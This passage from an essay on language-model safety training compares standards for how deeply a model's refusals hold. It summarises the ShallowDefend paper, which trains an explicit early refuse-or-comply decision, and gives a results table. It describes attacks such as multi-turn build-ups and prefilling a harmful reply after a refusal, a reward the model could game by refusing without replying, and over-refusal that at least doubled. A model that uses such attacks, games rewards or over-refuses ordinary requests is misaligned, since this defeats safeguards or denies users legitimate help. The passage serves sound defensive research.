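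Another possible aim is for the model to recover from any state, meaning everything in the conversation so far, including the unfinished answer. The argument for this aim is that harmful answers don't all develop in the same way. Lyu and colleagues' recovery-trained models, for example, still failed fairly often when harmful content followed the start of a refusal. A plot of depth along ordinary harmful answers wouldn't show this. But nobody can test every state, and this aim increases the risk of false stops. A release standard based on it therefore has to require recovery from a broad sample of states that the team didn't use in training.

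*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Davis and Microsoft, argues that if a few early tokens determine the rest of the answer, developers should put an explicit decision there, after a short assessment of the request, and train it well.

Training uses reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. One version rewards the model if its final decision is correct and a reply follows. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and never replying. The other version uses a judge to score the reply and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe.

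| Model | Training | Safe answers, average of five tests | Safe answers, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| | Reward for correct decision | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| | Reward from judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original model | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| | Reward for correct decision | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
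| | Reward from judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

All five tests use conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. Both versions had higher average safety than every other method the researchers used to train on the same data, but over-refusal at least doubled.

The decision controls the reply. When the researchers replaced it with "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they replaced it with "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave far more safe replies than they did, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. A model trained without the decision step was less safe than the original against human-written attacks, even though it still wrote an assessment first.

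An explicit decision is also easier to inspect than an apology, which may or may not lead to a complete refusal. A developer can log the decision, check it with a simple rule and find replies that contradict it.

The protection weakened when the researchers inserted part of a harmful reply after a "refuse" decision. The trained Llama model became gradually less safe as the inserted text grew longer, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. The researchers exclude this case from their claims because they assume an attacker can write only the user's messages. That assumption is reasonable for a hosted service that rejects part-written answers, but it fails for an open-weight model. The attacks were also fixed scripts, so the results don't show how the models would cope with an attacker who adapts to their replies. Even with fixed scripts, between a quarter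 and two-fifths of the human-written attacks succeeded.

The fourth view is that only the harm in the final output matters. If the user receives nothing dangerous, it makes no difference whether the model refused at the first token, deleted a bad passage or had its answer blocked by a filter. This standard avoids rewarding apologies for their own sake, and it fits safe-completion training, which judges the answer rather than the request. It also lets a company focus on whichever safeguard prevents the most harm.

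This is the right way to score an answer, but it doesn't specify which situations to test, and a low average harm score can come from a test that never included a harmful opening. It also treats the model and its filters as one system, which is no longer accurate once someone can run the model without the filters. A company whose service rejects part-written answers and checks text before displaying it can reasonably accept an early decision that holds up under repeated sampling and adaptive attacks. A developer releasing the weights can't rely on those controls, so its model also has to pass the prefix tests and the retest without them.
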